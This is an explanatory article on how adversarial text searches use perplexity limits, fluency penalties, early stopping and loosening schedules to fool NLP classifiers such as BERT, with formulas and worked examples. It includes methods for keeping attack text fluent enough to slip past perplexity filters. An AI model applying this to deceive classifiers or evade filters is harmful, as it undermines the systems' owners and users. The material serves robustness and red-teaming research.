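# Perplexity limits and early stopping in adversarial text perturbation

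## Perplexity and the search for adversarial text

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, although a human reader would still understand it as before. The alterations usually come from a perturbation search, a program that repeatedly edits the text and keeps the edits that move the model's output towards a chosen goal. These searches tend to drift into language that nobody would write. One remedy uses a language model to compute each edited text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to that model. The search rejects an edit, or ends, once the perplexity passes a limit.

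*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, describes an attack on a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier, based on the language model BERT, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After a program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the review as negative with 100% confidence. A human reader would call both versions positive.

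### Why text has no small distance

Much of the early research on adversarial examples dealt with images, where "small change" has a plain numerical meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, list the usual measures: the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the straight-line distance between the two images ($L_2$) and the largest change to any one pixel value ($L_\infty$). An attacker who works with the last of these accepts any altered image $x'$ for which

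$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is small enough, the two images look the same to a person whichever way the pixels moved, so $\delta$ is the only limit needed.

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. No word lies a thousandth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless", so a reader can see every edit. Two different texts are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives either. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence. Distances between word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) help somewhat, but ordinary embeddings often put opposites close together, because opposites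 appear in the same contexts. Many searches therefore use embeddings designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.

### The basic search

TextFooler, a program that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, illustrates the basic loop well. It can send texts to the target model and read the confidence scores, but it cannot access the model's internals. Given a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, it proceeds as follows.

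1. *Rank the words.* The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls, $I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$, with an extra term if the deletion alone flips the label. Function words such as "the" drop out of the list.
2. *Propose replacements.* For the most important word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours in embedding space and discards those with a different part of speech.
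3. *Score them.* It puts each candidate into the sentence, throws out those that change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic similarity measure, and queries the target model on the rest.
4. *Test and keep.* If some candidate flips the label, the program takes the flipping candidate closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, provided one lowers it at all, and goes on to the next word.

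The search fails if the list of words runs out first. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, describe a successful run as a chain of texts $x \to \hat{x}_1 \to \dots \to \hat{x}_k$ along which the probability of the true label $y^*$ keeps falling:

$$P(y^* \mid x) > P(y^* \mid \hat{x}_1) > \dots > P(y^* \mid \hat{x}_k).$$

Nothing in these inequalities concerns readability. Whatever keeps the text readable has to come from somewhere else.

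On movie reviews of about 20 words, Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. The program changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop in accuracy depended on the ranking step. When the program picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Some of the output was poor. For example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym for a different sense of "show".

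Researchers usually sum up such experiments with the attack success rate, the share of inputs for which the search changes the model's output as intended. They don't all use the same denominator. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set $D$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') \neq y \text{ and } f(x) = y\right],$$

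where $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold. For the movie reviews above this gives 74.5%. Dividing only by the reviews that the model got right before the attack gives 86.6%. Neither version contains a term for the quality of $x'$, so a high rate may reflect a good search or merely lax constraints. Morris and colleagues held the constraints equal and found that an older genetic algorithm searched better than TextFooler, the reverse of what the published success rates had suggested.

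Other searches replace parts of this loop. The *TextAttack* library treats every attack as a combination of a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits and a search method. The transformation might be a thesaurus or a masked language model, which fills in blanks. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), swaps that follow the target model's gradients tend to produce nonsense, while swaps from a masked language model read much better and still succeed. The search method might keep several partly edited texts at once (beam search) or produce new ones from the best of a population (a genetic algorithm). *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) separates these choices by defining the search space as all the edited texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. A perplexity limit shrinks that space,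 so a better search method can explore the remaining texts more thoroughly but can't reach those the limit excludes.

### The usual constraints

No single distance measure is enough, so designers combine several rough checks. Morris and colleagues sort these checks into four kinds and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that fails it. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" fails the check on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" fails the one on grammar. The spelling "5umm3r's" differs too much from the original characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and most of the grammar but looks tampered with.

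Programs enforce these constraints with measurable proxies: a similarity score between sentence encodings for meaning, a grammar checker or part-of-speech tagger for grammar, a cap on the share of words changed, and perplexity for fluency. The settings vary a lot. In *TextAttack*'s versions of two well-known attacks, one can change at most 20% of the words and the other at most 40%. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) reports that most attacks have no such cap and sometimes alter every word in a sentence. Guo and colleagues add perplexity to the search objective as a fluency penalty, which discourages awkward text without forbidding it.

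How strict a fluency check is also depends on which version of the text the program compares each edit with. One genetic algorithm compared each new edit with the previous version. A later variant compared it with the original, and Morris and colleagues expected a lower success rate for that reason. Comparing with the previous version is a weak check because small losses compound. If each edit may raise perplexity by 10%, ten edits can raise it by a factor of 2.6 without breaking the rule.

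### Computing perplexity

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. For a text $X$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right\}.$$

Take the actor's review and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

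| Token | Probability | $-\ln p$ | Probability after the swap | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect / Spotless | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.00125 | 6.68 |
| performance | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| by | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| actor | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Sum | | 11.51 | | 14.98 |

The original averages 11.51 / 5 = 2.30 per token, so its perplexity is $e^{2.30}$, or about 10. The swap raises the average to 3.00 and the perplexity to about 20. The single edit changed two probabilities, because "performance" is also a little less expected after "Spotless".

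The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric average of the number of real choices a model has for the next token. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time would have a perplexity of 10. Perfect prediction gives 1, a uniform guess gives the size of the vocabulary, and assigning probability zero to even one token that occurs in the text gives infinity.

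Averaging over a whole text hides local damage. When the same swap is made in a 50-token review that also starts at a perplexity of 10, the score rises only to about 10.7, although the perplexity of the five tokens around the edit still doubles from 10 to 20. Windowed perplexity addresses this by taking the highest perplexity in any short stretch of the text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) cuts the text into adjoining ten-token chunks for use in a perplexity filter (a defence that flags high-scoring inputs). *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) slides a ten-token window along one token at a time, so that a strange phrase isn't missed because it straddles two chunks.

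Conditional perplexity scores a passage given some context $C$, such as the sentence before it. Each probability in the formula becomes $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, C)$. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) gives the logarithm of the conditional perplexity. As the Shakespeare example suggests, context can matter. "Gonna" is ordinary in a text message but very strange in a sonnet, and a score is likely to reflect that only if it takes the rest of the poem into account.

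Perplexity also depends on how much context the model has when it predicts each token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example with GPT-2, which can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. On the same collection of Wikipedia text, GPT-2 scored 19.44 when the text was split into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped by half.

### The score belongs to a reference model

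The reference model, the language model that supplies the probabilities, is often not the model under attack. The choice of reference model matters more than one would expect from the formula.

One reason is tokenization. In the example above, the five probabilities multiply to 0.00001. If another model gives the sentence the same total probability but splits it into seven tokens, the sum of 11.51 is spread over seven terms and the perplexity drops from 10 to 5.2, though the second model predicts the sentence no better. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model splits a script absent from its training data into single bytes and gets a deceptively low perplexity. Dividing by the length in bytes removes the effect in the five-token example, because both models need 16.6 bits for 32 bytes, or 0.52 bits per byte. In practice, it only partly corrects for different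 vocabularies, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes, citing an earlier benchmark, Paloma.

Architecture and training data also shift the scale, as *Ask a Local* (2025) notes, and models can differ in which texts they score as surprising. *Institutional Books* (2026) tested n-gram models, which rely on counts of short sequences, as a less compute-intensive substitute for the perplexity of Qwen3, a modern neural model. The n-gram predictions agreed closely with one another but did not correlate with Qwen3's scores, although they helped identify extremely high values.

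A limit such as "perplexity below 100" means little unless the reference model and the way of handling context are specified. Comparing the perplexity of an edited text with that of its original is more reliable within a single search, where the model and context handling stay fixed.

### Naturalness, validity and detectability

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, separate two judgements made by human readers. An edited text is valid if readers still find the meaning that matters for the task, which for a sentiment classifier is the label. It is natural if they think a person wrote it. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is natural enough but changes the meaning, while "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but contains a mistake. Detectability by machine, meaning whether a program can tell the edited text from ordinary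 input, is a separate property.

Perplexity is at best a proxy for naturalness, which human ratings measure directly. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2, then spoiled them by repeating the last ten tokens of each three times. Perplexity did not rise for any passage, and the average fell from 412 to 14, though a few very short passages with enormous scores inflate the first figure. In a related test, deleting only the final punctuation mark, which hardly bothers a reader, raised the average from 169 to 280. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest perplexity in a small set of examples. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025)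 observes that code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity without being adversarial.

Perplexity is an even poorer guide to validity, since changing "good" to "bad" in a review barely affects its perplexity but reverses its label. Fluency also has no simple relationship to machine detection. In one financial test in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), adversarial documents averaged a perplexity of 11.4 and clean ones 20.1, so a filter that flagged high perplexity would tend to flag clean documents rather than adversarial ones.

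### Who runs these searches

Which of these properties matters depends on who is searching. Researchers and developers test robustness, meaning how well a model's output holds steady when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They need valid texts above all, because a classifier may be right to change its answer if the meaning has changed. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses a simple version of this test, replacing words with synonyms at rates of 30%, 50% and 100% instead of running a targeted search. Performance fell further as the rate rose.

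Adversarial training adds the edited texts to the model's training data under their original labels. An invalid text harms this training because it teaches the model a wrong answer. Speed also matters, so *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) limits the search to 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 during evaluation.

Red teams attack a system for its owner to find weaknesses before outsiders do, so they try to copy real attackers. Wang, Wang and colleagues worry about people who doctor reviews to smear a competitor or promote shoddy goods, and Gupta and colleagues worry about spam that slips past a filter. Those attackers have to get past the machine and then convince human readers, so they need text that is both valid and natural. Other attackers don't need both. Morris and colleagues mention people who share pirated documents, whose readers know that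 someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can follow it.

Word swaps still threaten some systems. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success against commercial sentiment-analysis services, and success rates of 38.7% and 65.0% in two tests on large language models. But *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that the classic edits, including synonym substitution and search-based recipes, barely changed the answers of Jev, a recent model for making calibrated decisions.

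## Formal analysis of bounds, penalties and stopping rules

A search can use perplexity in four ways. It can reject any candidate whose perplexity exceeds a bound, add a fluency penalty to its objective, pick the most fluent of the texts that succeeded, or stop when perplexity crosses the bound. These methods can return quite different texts even with the same reference model. Below, $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is an edited version, $J(x')$ is a score for how far the tested model's output has moved towards the goal, and $B$ is a perplexity bound. $B$ stays fixed here, although some searches change it from step to step.

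### Rejecting candidates above a bound

The simplest form is a hard constraint:

$$\text{maximise } J(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{PPL}(x') \le B.$$

A search with a hard perplexity bound returns the most effective text it finds within that bound. All texts within the bound count as equally fluent, so the search gains nothing by keeping perplexity well below it. If no text within the bound changes the model's output, the search fails. This matches the definition of Morris and colleagues, which requires a successful adversarial text to both fool the model and meet a set of linguistic constraints.

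A perplexity check applied after an attack has finished can only remove successes. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, used such a check to compare TextFooler with their own program, which rewrites whole sentences. They ran both programs, then discarded outputs whose perplexity was too high or whose meaning was too far from the original. If TextFooler stops at a synonym that triples the perplexity, the attack counts as a failure, even though the next synonym on the list might have worked within the limit. With the check inside the search loop, the program would have tried that synonym. On news articles, the classifier's accuracy after TextFooler was 84.0% under the stricter pair of limits and 66.7% under the looser pair. Some of that difference probably comes from the late check. The comparison between the two programs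 may also be a little unfair to TextFooler, which produces one text per article, while the rewriting program produces up to 100.

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, give an early explicit bound. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric, so a model is inconsistent if it finds a contradiction in one order and not in the other. For a pair $S$ of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, the degree of inconsistency is

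$$J(S) = \max\{0,\; p(\text{contradiction} \mid s_1, s_2) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid s_2, s_1)\}.$$

One of their three models broke the symmetry rule for 46% of the training pairs that it labelled as contradictions. To find new violations, the search takes ordinary sentences and changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from elsewhere, looking for a high $J$. Nonsense can also produce a high $J$, so they add a language model $p_{\mathcal{L}}$ and print the problem as

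$$\text{maximise } J(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p_{\mathcal{L}}(S) \le \tau.$$

The printed inequality is reversed. Log-probability rises as text becomes more ordinary, so the condition admits improbable sentences and excludes fluent ones. In the paper's description, the constraint instead keeps perplexity below $\tau$, and the search rules out ungrammatical sentences because their perplexity is high. The same inequality appears in the training objective. This looks like a notation error, and the condition should read $\log p_{\mathcal{L}}(S) \ge \tau$.

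Even the corrected version isn't quite a perplexity bound, because it uses the total log-probability and not the average per token. A 10-token sentence with a perplexity of 40 has a log-probability of −36.9, and a 20-token sentence with the same perplexity has −73.8. A threshold of −50 accepts the short one and rejects the long one. To bound perplexity itself, one has to divide by the number of tokens $N$:

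$$-\frac{1}{N}\log p_{\mathcal{L}}(S) \le \log B.$$

### Adding a fluency penalty

A penalty replaces the cut-off with a price. The search minimises

$$\ell(x') + \lambda \cdot C(x'),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, $C$ measures how surprising the text is, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The search returns the text with the best combined score, and nothing guarantees that its perplexity is below any particular value.

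How far such a search drifts depends a lot on the shape of $\ell$. Guo and colleagues use a margin loss, which is zero once the classifier prefers a wrong label by a chosen margin. After that, further damage to the text can't lower the loss, so the search can only reduce the perplexity penalty and a similar penalty for changes in meaning. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, look for texts that activate a chosen part of a language model as strongly as possible. Their objective has no such floor, so a large enough gain in activation can outweigh any increase in perplexity.

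The two methods also measure $C$ differently. Guo and colleagues sum the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens, while Thompson and colleagues average them. If an edit adds $d$ nats (units of surprise on the natural-log scale) to a text of $N$ tokens, the penalty rises by $\lambda d$ with the sum and by $\lambda d / N$ with the average. This hardly matters within one search, because both methods keep the number of tokens fixed and one can rescale $\lambda$. It matters when someone tunes $\lambda$ on short texts and reuses it on long ones, because with the average, the same edit adds a tenth as much to the penalty in a text ten times as long.

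Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing $\lambda$ in advance. They run eight values between 0.1 and 10 side by side and return a range of texts, from the most fluent to the most activating. Even a full range of prices can miss texts that a bound would find. Take three invented candidates:

| Candidate | $J$ | Perplexity | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 55 | 4 |
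| C | 10 | 148 | 5 |

With the combined score $J - \lambda \log \text{PPL}$, candidate B beats A only if $\lambda$ is below 4 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is above 6, so no value of $\lambda$ selects B, although a perplexity bound of 90 does.

### Picking the most fluent success

A program can also ignore perplexity until it has a set $\mathcal{A}$ of successful texts, and then return

$$x^* = \underset{x' \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\min}\ \text{PPL}(x').$$

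*Constraints First* (Bonlarron, Kornprobst and colleagues, 2023) uses this form outside adversarial work, to generate sentences for an eye clinic's reading test. Each sentence must have exactly 59 characters, use simple words and fit on three justified lines. Of more than three million sentences from children's books, only four met all the rules. Sentences that a language model rates as likely need not meet these rules, so the program first combines overlapping fragments of real text to build every sentence that does. In French this gave 7,028 sentences, which GPT-2 then ranked by perplexity.

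Ranking candidates by perplexity can't produce a fluent text if the search never generated one. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, edit English sentences to make them harder for programs to translate. Their simpler method, ATO-Direct, stores every candidate from every step and returns the one with the lowest perplexity. The returned texts still averaged a perplexity of 225, against 69 for the originals. The method also chooses from all the candidates, whether or not they are hard to translate. This favours lightly edited texts, and the method does usually replace only one to three words.

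Stopping an adversarial search early conflicts with ranking its results, because a program that stops at its first success has only one text to rank. Finding more successes takes more queries, and a program that keeps only the latest version may lose a success it already had. *iFlip* (2026), which repeatedly edits a text to change a classifier's label, succeeded less often without early stopping because later edits undid changes that had already worked. The extra rounds allowed more fluent text, though usually with more extensive edits. Storing every success and ranking them at the end avoids these losses, if the query budget allows.

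### Stopping when the bound is crossed

The fourth form treats the bound as a stopping rule:

```
current = original text
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    candidate = most effective edit of current
    if PPL(candidate) > B:
        return current, "failure"
    current = candidate
    if current changes the model's output:
        return current, "success"
return current, "failure"
```

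The program must return the last text inside the perplexity bound, so it checks perplexity before it overwrites `current`. If these steps are swapped, it returns a text that exceeds the limit, sometimes by a wide margin. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding one letter to "This film is good" to make "This film is goodd" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. The perplexity check must also come before the success check. Otherwise, a text that fools the model but exceeds the bound counts as a success.

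With the same bound and the same order of edits, until a candidate first crosses the bound, this search behaves like one that rejects candidates over the bound. At that point the stopping rule ends the search, while the rejecting search goes back to `current` and tries the next-best edit. The stopping rule can therefore never succeed where the rejecting search fails. It does save queries, which may be worthwhile if most searches that hit the bound would fail anyway.

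A stopping rule can also end a search once the text is good enough. *C³TG* (2025), a method for generating text with chosen attributes, revises a draft until a combined error score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.025 raised accuracy from 78.4% to 87.5% and the average number of rounds from 1.1 to 2.9. Lowering it further raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A perplexity bound works differently, because more rounds tend to push the text over the limit rather than closer to meeting it. But it probably also has to be tuned by experiment, since the formulas don't determine the right value.

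### How length changes the bound

Let $L$ be the total negative log-probability of a text with $N$ tokens, so that $\text{PPL} = e^{L/N}$. An edit that adds $d$ nats and leaves the number of tokens unchanged gives

$$\text{PPL}' = e^{(L+d)/N} = \text{PPL} \cdot e^{d/N}.$$

An edit with $d = 6$ makes the text about 400 times less probable. If the starting perplexity is 40, the edit raises it to about 54 in a text of 20 tokens but only to about 41 in a text of 200 tokens, an increase that few bounds would catch.

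One can also run the calculation backwards. If the bound is $r$ times the original perplexity, the edits may add at most

$$d_{\max} = N \ln r$$

nats in total. For $r = 1.5$ this is about 8 nats in the 20-token text and 81 in the 200-token text, or one 6-nat edit against thirteen.

The long text's larger allowance isn't obviously unfair, because it has ten times as many words to edit. But nothing makes the search spread out its edits. If all 81 nats fall on one 20-token sentence with an initial perplexity of 40, that sentence's perplexity rises to about 2,300, and the text as a whole still passes unless the search also limits windowed perplexity.

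Measured in nats, a fixed perplexity factor is a looser limit for long texts than for short ones. Xu and colleagues apply the same factors of 2 and 5 to every dataset. Their short movie reviews average 24 tokens and their long ones 305, so a factor of 2 allows roughly 17 nats in a short review and 211 in a long one (these token counts come from BERT, and GPT-2, which computes the perplexity, may split the words a little differently). Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, reword the abstracts of scientific papers to see whether AI reviewers change their scores. They keep only abstracts whose perplexity is at most 1.2 times the original. Even this smaller factor allows 36 nats in a 200-token abstract, more than four times what a factor of 1.5 allows in a 20-token sentence.

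Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, avoid the dependence on length by testing each replacement within a small window. A program may replace the word $x_i$ with $\tilde{x}_i$ only if

$$\log P(x_{i-W}, \dots, \tilde{x}_i, \dots, x_{i+W}) \ge \log P(x_{i-W}, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_{i+W}) - \delta,$$

with $W = 6$ words on each side and $\delta = 5$ nats. A replacement in the middle of a 20-word text faces the same test as one in a 2,000-word text. If each word is one token, the rule lets the perplexity of the 13-word window rise by a factor of at most $e^{5/13}$, or about 1.47. This holds for each replacement on its own, with the other words as in the original. Two neighbouring replacements can each pass and still clash with each other.

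The formula $e^{d/N}$ also assumes that the number of tokens stays the same. Suppose a program replaces "soon" with a stock phrase like "in the not too distant future", adding 5 tokens and 8 nats to the 20-token text. The total rises from 73.8 to 81.8 nats, so the new text is less probable, but its perplexity improves from 40 to about 26 because the program now divides the total by 25 instead of 20.

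### Perplexity can fall again

Stopping the first time perplexity crosses the bound can miss acceptable texts, because perplexity often rises and then falls when words have to change together. Xu and colleagues give the example of "I am". Suppose a program changes "I" to "they" in a 20-token text with a perplexity of 40, and the resulting "they am" adds 10 nats. Perplexity rises to 66, above a bound of 60. If the next edit changes "am" to "are" and removes 9.5 of those nats, perplexity falls to 41. A search that stops at the first crossing never reaches this second edit, and neither does one that rejects every candidate above the bound. Xu and colleagues' method can replace one, three or five words per step. The larger steps allow such changes, but on news articles they helped only under the looser pair of limits.

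The second method of Kalikman and colleagues, ATO-TwoPhase, goes much further out before it comes back. Its first phase makes a sentence hard to translate, with only a mild preference for grammatical text. The second phase then runs for 40 steps with low perplexity as its only goal. One of their examples goes as follows:

1. The original is "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today."
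2. The first phase ends with "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today."
3. Part of the way through the second phase, the text reads "Some other shopping clerk insulted anna at the supermarket today."
4. The final version is "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

Almost any sensible perplexity bound would have stopped this search in its first phase. Yet the average perplexity over 200 texts was 69.3 at the start and 68.5 at the end, and the final texts were still clearly harder to translate.

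This is good evidence that a search can recover from high perplexity partway through, but weaker evidence that allowing it is worthwhile. Readers rated the grammar of the final texts at 2.4 out of 5, against 4.0 for the originals. They gave ATO-Direct's output 2.9, although that output had more than three times the perplexity. The edited text also no longer mentions the Iraq Study Group. That doesn't matter for a translation test, which only needs difficult sentences, but it would ruin a robustness test, where the edited text must keep its original label. A bound on every step makes it harder for a search to move this far from the original.

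A compromise is to let the search cross the bound for a while but return only texts within it. The program stores any successful text within the bound and stops after several consecutive steps above it. *TRACE* (2026) uses a related rule for text built piece by piece. After the end of a sentence, the search stops only if perplexity rises over consecutive extensions. Letting a search cross the bound uses extra queries when it never returns within the bound.

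### Absolute and relative bounds

An absolute bound sets the same limit for every text, $\text{PPL}(x') \le B$, while a relative bound scales with the perplexity of the original, $\text{PPL}(x') \le r \cdot \text{PPL}(x)$. The two can differ greatly in effect because perplexity varies widely across ordinary texts, especially short ones. Thompson and colleagues report that 12-token extracts from a large text collection average 3.7 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The average corresponds to a perplexity of 40, and one standard deviation below and above it corresponds to 13 and 121. The table shows how many nats the edits may add to such extracts under each kind of bound.

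| Perplexity of the original | Absolute bound of 100 | Relative bound of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 nats | 8 nats |
| 40 | 11 nats | 8 nats |
| 121 | none; already above the bound | 8 nats |

If nats per token are normally distributed, about a fifth of these unedited extracts have a perplexity above 100. An absolute bound of 100 would exclude them before the search made any edits, but would allow the perplexity of a very plain sentence to rise more than sevenfold.

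The relative bound is therefore the better choice for a search that is meant to leave a text about as readable as it was. However, it sets a looser limit when the original is clumsy. With a relative bound of 2, a text that starts at a perplexity of 121 may rise to 242. Like any perplexity limit, it also doesn't protect meaning. In the film example above, changing "good" to "bad" raises the perplexity only to 237, so the same bound allows the reversal but rejects the harmless typo "goodd".

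Measuring against the latest version of the text lets small losses compound. Jia and colleagues object that it also makes the set of permitted texts hard to define, because changing one word can allow or forbid changes to others. They fix the list of permitted replacements for each position before the search begins. This lets them prove, for some inputs, that a model's answer holds for every combination of replacements. A typical long movie review has about $10^{31}$ such combinations.

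An absolute bound makes more sense when the edited text has to pass a perplexity filter, since a filter normally has no original to compare it with. The same text can pass one kind of bound and fail the other. The edited sentence, about Marta, has a perplexity of 70, and the original, about the Iraq Study Group, has a perplexity of 20, so the edit passes an absolute bound of 100 but fails a relative bound of 2. A designer can enforce both bounds by requiring $\text{PPL}(x') \le \min\{B,\ r \cdot \text{PPL}(x)\}$, but then a text that starts above $B$ can pass only if the edits lower its perplexity.

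## Thresholds that loosen or tighten during the search

A perplexity bound doesn't have to stay the same throughout a search. A loosening schedule starts with a strict bound and raises it with the number of search steps. For example, the bound might start at 1.1 times the original perplexity and rise in a straight line to 1.5 times:

$$B_t = \text{PPL}(x)\left(1.1 + 0.4\,\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

$t$ is the index of the edit being considered, starting from 1, and $T$ is the number of edits over which the bound rises. After edit $T$, the bound stays at 1.5.

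The main reason to loosen the bound gradually is that a greedy search picks the most effective edit the bound allows, however much it reduces fluency. With a fixed bound of 1.5, the first edit can use up nearly the whole allowance, which a stricter initial bound prevents. Attacks on easy inputs, which need only an edit or two, also succeed while the bound is still strict, so the edited versions should stay close to the originals. Attacks on hard inputs can reduce fluency further as the bound loosens.

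### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a 20-token review has a perplexity of 40, and a classifier gives its correct label a confidence of 0.90. The label flips once the confidence drops below 0.50. The final perplexity cap is 60, or 1.5 times the original, so the edits can add up to 8.1 nats in total. The search can choose from five edits, each to a different word, and their effects are additive.

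| Edit | Fall in confidence | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 7.4 |
| B | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.09 | 1.4 |

The next table follows a greedy search under a fixed cap of 60 and under the schedule above with $T = 4$.

| Step | Fixed cap | Perplexity | Confidence | Schedule | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40 | 0.90 | | 40 | 0.90 |
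| 1 | 60 | 58 (edit A) | 0.60 | 48 | 46 (edit B) | 0.78 |
| 2 | 60 | stuck | | 52 | 51 (edit C) | 0.67 |
| 3 | | | | 56 | 55 (edit D) | 0.57 |
| 4 | | | | 60 | 59 (edit E) | 0.48 |

Under the fixed cap, the search takes edit A because it lowers the confidence most. That leaves 0.7 nats under the cap, but every remaining edit adds at least 1.4, which would raise the perplexity to at least 62. The search fails with the label unchanged. Under the schedule, edit A exceeds the first bound of 48, so the search takes edit B instead. Edit A never fits within the later bounds, and the four edits that add fewer nats flip the label at a perplexity of 59.

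The schedule has added one successful attack here, but the text isn't especially fluent. Its perplexity is just under the cap, and the attack changed four words.

### What counts as a step

The outcome of the example depends on how the program counts $t$. If it numbers the edits from 0, the bounds for the first four edits are 44, 48, 52 and 56. The search then accepts edits D, C and E, which lowers the confidence to 0.60, but edit B would raise the perplexity to 59, above the fourth bound. If $t$ counts accepted edits, the bound stays at 56 and the search fails. If $t$ counts rounds, including those in which no edit fits, the bound rises to 60 in the next round and edit B flips the label.

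The program could also count queries to the tested model, but then attacks on long texts would get much further through the schedule than attacks on short ones. In one set of tests on BERT in *Searching for a Search Method*, greedy search averaged 810 queries per successful attack on long Yelp reviews and 35 on short movie reviews. If the bound rose from 1.1 to 1.5 over 500 queries, a typical Yelp attack would reach 1.5 well before it finished, while a typical movie-review attack would end with the bound at about 1.13.

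The choice of $T$ matters for the same reason. If most successful attacks need four edits, a schedule spread over 20 edits has only reached 1.18 when they finish, so the schedule is close to a strict fixed bound.

Some schedules depend on position in the text rather than on how long the search has been running. The text generator in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) gives its control goal a weight of $w_t = w(1 - t/L)$, where $t$ is a token's position and $L$ is the length of the text, so the weight falls from the beginning of the text to the end.

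### When a strict start does harm

A strict first bound can block an edit that the next edit would have repaired. Suppose a program changes "an excellent film" to "an fine film" in the 20-token review, which adds 6 nats and raises the perplexity from 40 to 54. Changing "an" to "a" then removes 5 nats and lowers the perplexity to 42. A fixed cap of 60 allows both edits, but the schedule rejects "an fine film" because 54 is above its first bound of 48. The bound reaches 56 by the third edit, but by then other edits have probably raised the perplexity too much to allow the change. After edit B, for instance, "an fine film" would raise the perplexity to 62. A fixed cap of 60 can also block a repairable edit, but only if that edit raises the perplexity above 60.

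The schedule can also produce less fluent text than the fixed cap. Suppose edit A raised the perplexity only to 50 and flipped the label on its own. The fixed-cap search would accept it and stop after one changed word. The scheduled search would reject it at the first step and, as before, work through edits B to E, ending with four changed words and a perplexity of 59. The schedule guarantees that an input which succeeds at step $t$ has a perplexity of at most $B_t$, but not that easy inputs come out more fluent.

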